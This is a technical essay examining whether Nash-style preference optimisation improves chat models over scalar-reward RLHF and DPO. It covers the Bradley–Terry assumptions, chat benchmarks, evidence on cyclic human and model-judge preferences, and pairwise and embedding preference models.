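# Whether moving beyond scalar rewards improves aligned chat models

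## Scalar rewards and the case against them

Preference alignment, a late stage in training a chat model, shows the model which of two answers people prefer. A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that begins a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about senators, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, including preference alignment, answers in two sentences and stops.

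Most developers align chat models with a scalar reward, a single number for each response to a given prompt, where a higher number means a better response. They learn the numbers from people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the model to write responses that score highly. A newer family of methods does not use a scalar reward. It includes Nash-MD, SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), DNO (Direct Nash Optimization) and INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization). These methods work from the choice between two responses and train the model towards a Nash policy, meaning one that wins at least half the time against every other policy. (A "policy" is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.) Several of these methods have reportedly achieved higher benchmark scores than scalar-reward training, and the usual explanation is that human preferences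 are too complicated for one number. That explanation is a separate claim from the scores, and judging how far the scores support it takes some technical background.

### From pairs of answers to a reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes it in three phases. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a labeller picks the better one. Labellers compare answers instead of grading them because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find comparisons easier (*RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong et al., 2024).

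To turn choices into numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry (BT) model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that response y beats response y' on prompt x as

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a win probability of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change them.

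Using the formula means assuming two things about people's preferences. The first is that all responses to a prompt fall in a single ranking, so if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must also tend to prefer A to C. The second is that the margins add up in a fixed way, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. People's choices could easily violate the second assumption while still following a single ranking. A scalar score would then still work, and only the logistic formula would need replacing. Critics of scalar rewards often attack both assumptions at once.

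Developers usually build the reward model from the SFT model itself, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They fit it by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the collected pairs, where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller passed over. The final phase trains the policy π to maximise

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. The usual optimiser is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.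 It requires holding several large models in memory, and Dong and colleagues describe it as hard to tune.

### DPO and its iterative version

Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning step could go. The objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so computing it is out of the question for a language model. Solving the same equation for the reward, however, gives

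r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

and the awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. It disappears as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and that difference is all the BT formula ever uses. Putting the policy in the reward's place produces the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

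Minimising this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. (In practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, Lambert notes, and the rejected one's falls further.)

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the scalar assumption, since β log(π/π_ref) is itself a reward that assigns one number to each response. Rafailov and colleagues make the same point, describing their procedure as fitting a Bradley-Terry model under another parameterisation. DPO therefore counts as a scalar-reward method for the question of whether scalar rewards hold chat models back.

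In its original form, DPO learns offline from a fixed set of pairs collected before training. As training proceeds, the model's answers look less and less like the ones in the data. Dong and colleagues illustrate how large this drift can be with a figure from Anthropic's early work on its assistant, in which the trained model gave responses, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them. A fixed data set provides little information about responses so different from those it contains.

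Iterative DPO fixes this by collecting new pairs during training. In the recipe of Dong and colleagues, each round uses 20,000 new prompts. The current model writes several responses to each, half at a higher sampling temperature (more random) and half at a lower one. A scalar reward model ranks the responses, because fresh human labels would cost too much, and the best and worst form a new training pair. DPO then runs on all the pairs gathered so far, with the SFT model as the fixed reference. The cycle runs for three rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that the procedure still takes a lot of computation, because responses must be generated and labelled again in every round.

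Dong and colleagues also trained a pairwise preference model but chose a scalar reward to rank responses. Ranking n responses takes n evaluations with a scalar reward and far more with a model that compares two at a time, and a scalar is easier to adjust with a length penalty. They call the BT model a useful approximation that may miss some of the complexity of human preference.

### The general preference function

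Four of the same people, including Dong and Xiong, take a harder line in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They call the existence of a reward function and the BT formula "strong assumptions" and build a theory without them. The two positions are compatible, since an approximation can be both useful and wrong, so the dispute is about how much the error matters in practice.

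What replaces the reward is a general preference function, P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that y is preferred to y' on prompt x. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read it as the chance that a randomly chosen person would pick y. They ask one thing of it, that the two directions of a comparison agree:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x).

These probabilities need not come from scores, so general preference functions include not only every BT model but also many functions that no BT model fits. The simplest of these contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When cycles are possible, there may be no best response, so methods built on this function look for a Nash policy instead of a maximum. To compare two policies, one averages P over prompts and over responses drawn from each policy.

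Munos and colleagues also raise objections that do not depend on cycles. One is that maximising reward can conflict with winning comparisons even where the BT formula is exactly right. For example, one policy might always produce responses with reward 3, while another produces a response with reward 10 in 40% of cases and one with reward 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average reward, 4 against 3, but the first wins about 57% of the comparisons between them. When the BT formula holds, the highest-reward response to a prompt wins at least half of its comparisons with any other response, so a policy that always gives that response meets both goals. The goals conflict only when something, such as the KL penalty or the limits of the model, keeps training from reaching that policy.

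Another objection is that a fitted reward depends on which responses were in the training pairs, because each score comes from comparisons with the others in the pool. A model that takes both responses as input has much less of this problem. But the objection relies on the claim that BT is wrong. If BT were exactly right and the data were plentiful, the true reward would fit every pair equally well, wherever the pairs came from.

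### The three benchmarks

The evidence for the newer methods comes largely from three tests of chat ability.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. In the procedure described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction. Many papers also report a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which uses a regression to remove the estimated effect of answer length on the judge.

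Arena-Hard v0.1 uses 500 harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and need for domain knowledge, discarded the low-rated ones, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. The judge compares the tested model's answer with that of GPT-4-0314, a March 2023 version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, to offset any bias towards one position.

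MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of these benchmarks. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions by hand, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay. GPT-4 usually grades each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the benchmark score is the average grade.

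All three rely on a language model as judge. Zheng and colleagues defend this practice by citing their finding that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But the scores still depend considerably on how the judge is set up. When Dong and colleagues switched to another standard AlpacaEval configuration, the same model's length-controlled win rate rose from 31.3% to 37.2%.

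The benchmarks also differ in how finely they distinguish models. Li and colleagues found that, among pairs of 20 leading models from early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% with confidence, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. A gain of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench therefore means very little.

This evidence itself relies on scalars throughout. MT-Bench gives each answer a single grade, and Li and colleagues compute Arena-Hard's final scores with a Bradley–Terry model. Such scores can show that one model does better than another, but they cannot represent a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

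Arena-Hard now has two versions, v0.1 and v2.0, whose scores are not on a common scale because both the prompts and the judges changed. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a listing of the benchmark's code repository, describes v2.0 as having 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 as judges. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a page that collects published scores, indicates that v2.0 results have been appearing since at least September 2025. Wizwand still keeps separate entries for v0.1.

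A set of results from Dong and colleagues gives a sense of typical figures. All three models start from the same base, LLaMA-3-8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (LC win rate, %) | Arena-Hard v0.1 (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 7.69 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 8.17 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 8.46 |

Switching from offline to iterative DPO added nearly nine points on AlpacaEval and nearly seven on Arena-Hard, with a scalar reward in both cases. A Nash-style method that also samples fresh responses every round should gain some of the same benefit from that sampling, so offline DPO is the wrong baseline for it.

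### The argument in four premises

The case for moving beyond scalar rewards is seldom set out in full, but it needs all of the following:

1. Preferences over chat responses cannot be represented by one score per response.
2. This is an important cause of the failures of models trained on scalar rewards.
3. Nash-style training repairs it.
4. The gains on the benchmarks show the repair.

A benchmark gain may be real even if the explanation for it is wrong. The error might not matter to a developer who only wants a better model, but it should matter to anyone deciding what to fix next.

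To show that no single score can represent people's preferences, researchers would have to find preference cycles among real chat responses, and more of them than careless labelling would produce from a consistent ranking. A poor fit to the BT formula is not enough, since another formula with one score per response might fit well. Ye and colleagues offer as possible further evidence that reward models predict only around 70% of human choices correctly. That figure is hard to interpret, because a flawless reward model would also be right 70% of the time if 70% of people preferred one answer in every pair.

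Even if preference cycles exist, showing that they cause the failures of scalar-trained models would require an experiment that changes only the form of the preference signal, from scalar to pairwise, and keeps the data and base model fixed. If cycles are the cause, the failures should shrink under the pairwise signal and persist under a scalar reward trained on cleaner and more plentiful labels. If they don't persist, the likelier cause is noise or overoptimization, in which training against a learned proxy keeps raising the proxy's score after true quality has stopped improving. Ye and colleagues themselves warn that a policy trained hard against a learned pairwise model can exploit its errors in the same way, so dropping the scalar does not protect against overoptimization.

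Whether Nash-style training fixes the problem depends partly on the algorithm. The preference signal used in training must be able to represent a cycle, and the procedure must end up near that signal's Nash policy in practice as well as in the proofs. A Nash policy is preferred at least half the time, on average, against any opponent, so the natural test is to compare the trained model with many opponents, preferably including some trained specifically to beat it.

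The claim that benchmark gains come from fixing the flaw in scalar rewards needs the most evidence. The new method would have to beat iterative DPO tuned with equal care, using the same starting model, prompts, number of rounds and source of labels. Its advantage would have to hold under a different judge and after correcting for length. Ideally, the advantage would be largest on the kinds of prompt where people's preferences run in cycles, since the theory predicts a benefit there that good tuning in general would not explain. Lambert gives some reason to doubt that such an advantage would appear. He lists DNO among the many relatives of DPO and considers the choice between such algorithms far less important than the initial model and the data.

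## Intransitive preferences, label noise and disagreement

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving out exact ties, a scalar reward can capture a group's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. In their definition, a reward captures the preferences if it gives y a higher number than y', by any margin, whenever a majority prefers y to y'. Any cycle of more than three responses also contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

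The first premise, that one score per response cannot represent preferences over chat responses, is therefore a factual claim about cycles. It is hard to check because several things look like cycles in preference data, and some of them are compatible with scalar rewards.

### A poor fit, a cycle and a divided public

Preferences can follow a clear ranking and still violate the Bradley–Terry (BT) formula. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. Given the first two rates, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time. A BT model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks A, B and C correctly but gets every probability wrong, predicting about 61% for A against B and for B against C, and 72% for A against C.

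*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences like these into a linear part, which comes from scores, and a cyclic part, which is the remainder. The paper notes that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. This is true of the example, which has a large cyclic part but no cycle.

A poorly fitted scalar reward can favour a response that loses a majority vote, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank three responses y1, y2, y3, and three others rank them y3, y1, y2. A majority of three to two prefers y3 to each of the other responses. The BT fit nevertheless gives y1 the highest score, because all five labellers prefer y1 to y2. A policy that maximises this reward will always give y1, although most labellers prefer y3. A scalar reward that ranked the responses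 y3, y1, y2 would match every majority.

A single judge can have truly cyclic preferences. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as judges, describes three answers to an open question. Answer A ranks first for rigor, second for vividness and third for detail. Answer B ranks first for detail, second for rigor and third for vividness. Answer C ranks first for vividness, second for detail and third for rigor. A judge who picks whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The judge has made no mistake, and repeating the comparisons will give the same result.

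A group's majority preferences can also be cyclic when no individual's are. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. No single set of scores can match all three majority preferences, although a separate set for each group would match every individual's ranking.

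Finally, a consistent ranking combined with careless labelling can produce cycles that reflect nobody's preferences at all.

The BT model cannot represent a cycle, whatever its cause. In a symmetric cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall. The best-fitting BT model must predict each response's actual total number of wins, and only equal scores do this. It therefore gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however much data it has.

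It is possible to distinguish a cycle in one judge's preferences from a cycle caused by disagreement among consistent people. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of the three statements, averaged over any mixture of consistent people, add up to at most 2. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the same condition in the form P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1. The three equal groups in Condorcet's paradox reach the limit exactly, since three times two-thirds is 2. The probabilities in the 70% cycle add up to 2.1, so no population of consistent people could produce it. Random errors can't push a mixture over the limit, because they pull every probability towards one half. The test requires many judgments of each pair to estimate the three probabilities well.

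### How many cycles noise produces

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each of the three pairwise judgments comes out wrong independently with probability ε. There are two ways to get a cycle. Either the judgment of A against C is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability ε(1 − ε)², or that judgment is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). Together:

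P(cycle) = ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.3, a judge who is right 70% of the time produces cycles in 21% of triples, almost as many as the 25% expected from random guessing.

A single judgment per pair therefore provides very little evidence about whether the cycles are real, while repeated judgments provide much more. The table below shows how often a cycle appears when the majority of judgments decides each pair, both for a true ranking in which the better response wins each comparison 70% of the time and for a true cycle with the same win rate.

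| Judgments per pair | True ranking, 30% error | True 70% cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 37% |
| 5 | 14% | 59% |
| 15 | 5% | 86% |

With more judgments, cycles caused by noise disappear and real ones become clearer. Most preference data can't be used for this test because labellers usually see only two answers to each prompt.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect. Yu and colleagues cite 65.7% agreement among the people who labelled AlpacaEval's human comparison data. If all disagreement came from random error at rate ε around one shared ranking, two annotators would agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), and the cycle rate would be exactly half the disagreement rate. About 17% of triples would then appear cyclic, even though the shared ranking has no cycles.

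The same 65.7% could also come from people who make no mistakes but want different things, such as short answers or thorough ones. The agreement rate can't distinguish these cases, but having one person compare all three pairs could. Differences of taste between people then can't produce cycles, but that person's own errors still can. If the same person repeats the comparisons, the errors should change between rounds, while a real cycle should remain.

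### Are cycles almost inevitable?

Liu and colleagues argue that majority preferences are likely to contain cycles. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. If every way of dividing a population among those rankings is equally likely, about 6% of the divisions produce a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle somewhere among the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

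For that proof they assume that each labeller has a strict ranking of all n responses, drawn at random and independently of the other labellers. In the simpler version every ranking is equally likely. In the more general one, the Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ. A labeller's first choice is a random draw with probabilities proportional to the weights, the second choice is a draw from what remains, and so on. For any fixed number of labellers m, as long as m is at least 3 and all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds,

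P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that may depend on m and the bounds. The probability approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately.

The conclusion depends on whether "human preferences" means those of the whole population or those of a sampled panel. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The population's preferences therefore have no cycles, and a scalar reward describes them perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from sampling. A panel of m people gets some close comparisons wrong by chance, and the number of close comparisons grows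 with the number of responses. If the responses were fixed and the weights differed, the cycles would disappear as the panel grew. In the version with all rankings equally likely, the population is split exactly in half on every pair, so it has no majority preference to represent.

The theorem is about small panels, so it isn't evidence that the public has cyclic preferences. It does apply to a developer who takes the majority vote of three labellers as the truth. A single cycle anywhere among the n responses counts as a failure in the theorem, but many such cycles would make no difference to training. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A policy that always gives the fourth response can't lose a majority comparison, and a scalar reward that put it first would lead to the same policy.

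For training, it matters more whether there is a Condorcet winning response, which is Liu and colleagues' term for one that a majority prefers to every alternative. There always is one if preferences have no cycles, and there may be one even if they do. They prove that, without a KL penalty or ties, the Nash policy gives a single response exactly when a Condorcet winning response exists, and otherwise must mix several. Under the Luce model, the probability that such a response exists shrinks roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is 1/√n with three labellers and 1/n with any even number.

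They present this as good news, since a policy that mixes responses preserves minority preferences, while fully optimised RLHF tends to settle on one response. But the lack of a winner has the same cause as the cycles, which is that a small panel is judging many responses. And when there is a winner, the Nash policy preserves minority preferences no better than a scalar reward does. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, it always gives the first.

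Liu and colleagues caution that labellers in practice rank only a few responses, and that developers stop training well before the policy converges. No one has yet bounded how much a scalar reward loses by ignoring cycles, which they list as an open problem.

### From gambles to chat answers

The papers on Nash-style methods offer surprisingly little experimental evidence on whether people's preferences over chat responses contain cycles. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that real human preferences often show cyclic patterns. It cites four works: a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky, an article on nontransitive dice, a book on Condorcet's paradox, and the paper by Munos and colleagues that introduced Nash learning from human feedback. Only Tversky's is an experiment on whether individual people choose in cycles.

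Tversky's participants chose between lotteries from a series in which each prize was slightly larger and slightly less likely than the one before. The difference in chances between neighbouring lotteries is easy to overlook, so a person may choose the larger prize each time. Between the first and last lotteries the difference is too big to overlook, and the same person may choose the better chance, which completes a cycle of preferences. Something similar might happen with chat answers if each is a little more fluent and a little less accurate than the one before.

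People often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so Tversky defined preference by the probability of choosing one option over the other. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Tversky took violations of this condition as evidence of intransitive preferences.

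Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed this in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which re-examined Tversky's data and those from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. They applied Condorcet's paradox to a single person. Someone whose ranking varies equally often between A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. That violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's ranking is consistent at every moment. A better test is whether the three probabilities add up to at most 2, and Tversky's data pass it. They found that data from many of the studies designed to elicit cycles are consistent with transitive preferences that vary, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking.

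Not everyone accepts this method. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts it with an approach that assumes a person has one set of true preferences during a block of trials and attributes the variation to random errors. Under that approach, researchers have to measure the error rate before they can judge whether preferences are transitive. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's lottery task. A model in which people compare lotteries one feature at a time fitted most participants well and predicted many of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity. However, *Risky Decision Making* lists several later attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern.

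Some people may well make cyclic choices between carefully designed gambles. But the evidence is too disputed to support a general claim that human preferences are cyclic, let alone a claim that preferences between chat responses are.

No published study seems to have had the same people repeatedly compare three or more chat responses to a prompt and then reported how often they chose in cycles. Such an experiment would settle the matter for chat, and it is quite feasible. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants chose 15 times between each pair of five items, in three categories: art, brands and gambles. Most people's choices varied from one repetition to the next but were consistent with a transitive model.

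In place of such measurements, researchers sometimes build the cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a preference model on a "cyclic preference dataset" made from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The procedure looks for three responses in which A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty, and labels them a cycle. This is a fair test of whether a model can represent cycles, but no rater expressed one, since the criterion changed from one pair to the next.

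### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Language models that act as judges sometimes have cyclic preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a paper on long answers to questions, GPT-4o's choices violated transitivity in 4.7% of the triples tested, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. By the formula above, independent errors in 5%, 14% and 19% of judgments would be enough to produce these rates.

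Other findings suggest that poor judgment accounts for part of the problem. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models and finds that the more capable ones make choices with fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and cycles is −0.67 on material from Quora. Models that strongly favour either the first or the second option shown are also more likely to have cycles. Excluding them leaves 14 models and weakens the correlation to −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation is no longer statistically significant.

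*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation for intransitive preferences. A model may draw on several competing rankings, each consistent, and its pooled choices then form cycles as a divided electorate's do. These cycles are not arbitrary noise, so averaging over more samples will not remove them, but they also don't require a judge whose underlying preferences are circular.

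If the cycles are errors, removing them should help, and two studies have tried this. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had judges compare ten responses to each problem and graphed each judge's preferences, with an arrow for each one. Even with GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the graphs for programming problems (the HumanEval benchmark) and 38% of those for mathematics problems (MATH) contained a cycle. A low error rate could produce these figures, because ten responses make 45 pairs and one wrong arrow is usually enough to create a cycle. If the responses had a true order, independent errors in 3% of the comparisons would put a cycle in about two-thirds of the graphs, and errors in 1.3% would put one in more than a third.

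Their method, GED, adds together the graphs of several judges and then deletes arrows until no cycle is left, using a fast approximate algorithm to keep the total deleted weight small. They first used it to pick the best of ten responses by Qwen2-72B, an open model. Deleting the cycles raised the average score over five benchmarks from 54.87 to 56.05 with three small models as judges, and from 53.07 to 55.02 with Qwen2-72B as the only judge.

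The gains vary greatly between tasks. Averaged over the four judges that Hu and colleagues tested individually, deleting cycles added 3.9 points on HumanEval but only 1.0 on AlpacaEval. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a cycle on HumanEval must contain an error or an arbitrary choice between equally good answers. AlpacaEval is closer to ordinary chat, where real cycles are possible, and Qwen2-72B's score there rose by only 0.13 points.

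Hu and colleagues also trained models on the selected responses. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, had another model write eight responses to each, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the response that GED ranked first. A reward model then scored the result at 67.17 on average, against 66.14 after training on randomly chosen responses and 65.07 before any training. In this experiment they didn't test combining the judges without removing the cycles, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the cycles. The proof that GED recovers the true preferences doesn't help here, because it assumes those preferences contain no cycles.

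ELSPR, a method from Yu and colleagues, cleans the data used to train judges. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max, a large proprietary model, compare 14 models' responses to AlpacaEval's instructions, with each pair presented in both orders. Where the judgments formed cycles, they re-ranked the responses involved by number of wins and discarded the judgments that conflicted with the new ranking, which left about 80% of the data. They then trained one version of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the full set and another on the cleaned set, and tested both on the responses of seven other models.

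Their measure of non-transitivity fell from 64.28% to 50.50% on average. Training on less data does not explain the drop. When each judge was tested on the kind of instructions it had trained on, the average was about 60% with the full data, 60% after removing a random fifth, and 47% after the targeted cleaning.

These percentages are much higher than a simple count of cycles would be. Yu and colleagues count the share of responses that belong to a group in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any response to any other, excluding groups in which every pair is tied. They record a tie whenever the judge's verdict changes with the order of presentation. Suppose the judge clearly prefers A to B but can't separate C from either. All three responses count as non-transitive, although a judge with an ordinary scalar score could give the same verdicts if it couldn't detect small differences in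 score.

ELSPR's results do not show whether the cycles were noise or real preferences, because a model trained on consistent labels should become more consistent in either case. Agreement with people is a more informative measure, but it rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a change that could easily be chance with around 650 questions in the human data. There was also little room for improvement, as the annotators agreed with one another only 65.7% of the time.

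Yu and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output. If Qwen2.5-Max prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at that setting, the cycle is probably repeatable rather than random noise. It may still be an error, in the sense that no person shares it. Asking the same judge again won't show whether it is, so one would have to vary the judge or the instructions, and also ask people about the same triples. Until someone does, a training method that preserves a model judge's cycles may be preserving the judge's mistakes.

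## Preference models that can represent cycles

A training method can respond to preference cycles only if the model that labels its training pairs can represent them. Developers build such models in two ways. A pairwise model reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one beats the other. An embedding model reads each response separately, as a scalar reward model does, but describes it with several numbers instead of one. Both kinds have beaten Bradley–Terry (BT) rewards in accuracy tests, but it is far from clear that their ability to represent cycles is the reason.

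### Reading both responses at once

A pairwise model takes the prompt and the two responses, one after the other, as a single input. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes two designs. PairRM, an early pairwise model, puts separators between the three texts and adds a classifier at the end. Munos and colleagues instead ask the model in words which of two summaries is better and take the score from its next-word prediction. In both designs, the scores for A against B and B against C don't constrain the score for A against C, so the model can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

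The verdict also depends on the order of the responses. A language model processes text from left to right, so its processing of the second response can draw on the first, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order in the training data helps, but according to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* the output remains highly asymmetric. Suppose a model gives A a 70% chance of winning when A comes first, and B a 45% chance when B comes first. The two figures should add up to 100%. Averaging over both orders gives A 62.5% and removes the inconsistency, but doubles the computation.

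Without that correction, position bias can itself create cycles. If three responses are equally good and the model favours whichever comes first, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when the pairs are shown in those orders.

Pairwise models also take a lot of compute to run on many responses, because K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Five responses make 10 pairs, and 64 make 2,016. Running each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. A scalar reward model runs only once per response, so 5 or 64 times.

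The extra computation can improve accuracy. Ye and colleagues trained a BT reward model and a pairwise model from the same starting model on the same preference data. They tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. Starting from LLaMA3-8B, the BT model scored 87.8% in the Reasoning category and the pairwise model scored 94.8%. Safety rose from 87.7% to 89.5%, while Chat and Chat-Hard, a set of trickier chat questions, changed by half a point or less. With the smaller Gemma-2B-it, Reasoning rose by 6.5 points and the other categories changed by less than two. Poor tuning of the baseline probably doesn't explain the gains, since Ye and colleagues had tuned the training settings mainly for the BT model.

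Cycles are also an unlikely explanation, because the Reasoning category consists of maths and code, where real cycles should be rare. But a model that sees two solutions side by side can look for the step at which they diverge. It would have that advantage even if everyone's preferences followed a perfect ranking.

### A vector for each response

The General Preference embedding Model (GPM), introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids the quadratic number of readings. It reads each response once and turns it into a vector v of 2k numbers. The score for y against y' is

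s(y ≻ y' | x) = ⟨R v(y), v(y')⟩, with P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(s).

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. R is a fixed matrix that splits the entries into pairs and rotates each pair by a quarter turn. It is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. GPM therefore has no position bias, because it gives the same preference whichever response comes first.

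With only two numbers per response, v(y) = (a, b) and v(y') = (a', b'), the score is

s = ab' − a'b.

If the second number is always 1 and the first is a reward r, the score becomes r(x, y) − r(x, y'), which is the BT model. Letting both numbers vary allows cycles. For vectors of length 1 at angles θ and θ', the score is sin(θ' − θ). If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, each step from A to B, B to C and C back to A is a turn of 120°, so all three scores are sin 120° ≈ 0.866. Since σ(0.866) is about 0.70, this reproduces the earlier 70% cycle, which a BT model can't represent.

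Vectors of 2n numbers are enough to match any set of pairwise probabilities among n responses, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. In practice, GPM's developers used between two and eight numbers. They also scaled the vectors to length 1 and added a gate, a component that weights each pair of numbers based on the prompt. During training they divided the score by 0.1, which allows much more confident predictions. The score of 0.866 becomes 8.66, which raises the predicted preference from 70% to above 99.9%.

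### The test on constructed cycles

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, its developers used four data sets of 216 to 363 examples, made up of the artificial cycles they had built from UltraFeedback's ratings. They trained GPM and a BT reward model on each set for 50 passes, starting both from Gemma-2B-it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four sets, while the BT model scored 50.0% on one and 61.6% to 62.9% on the others.

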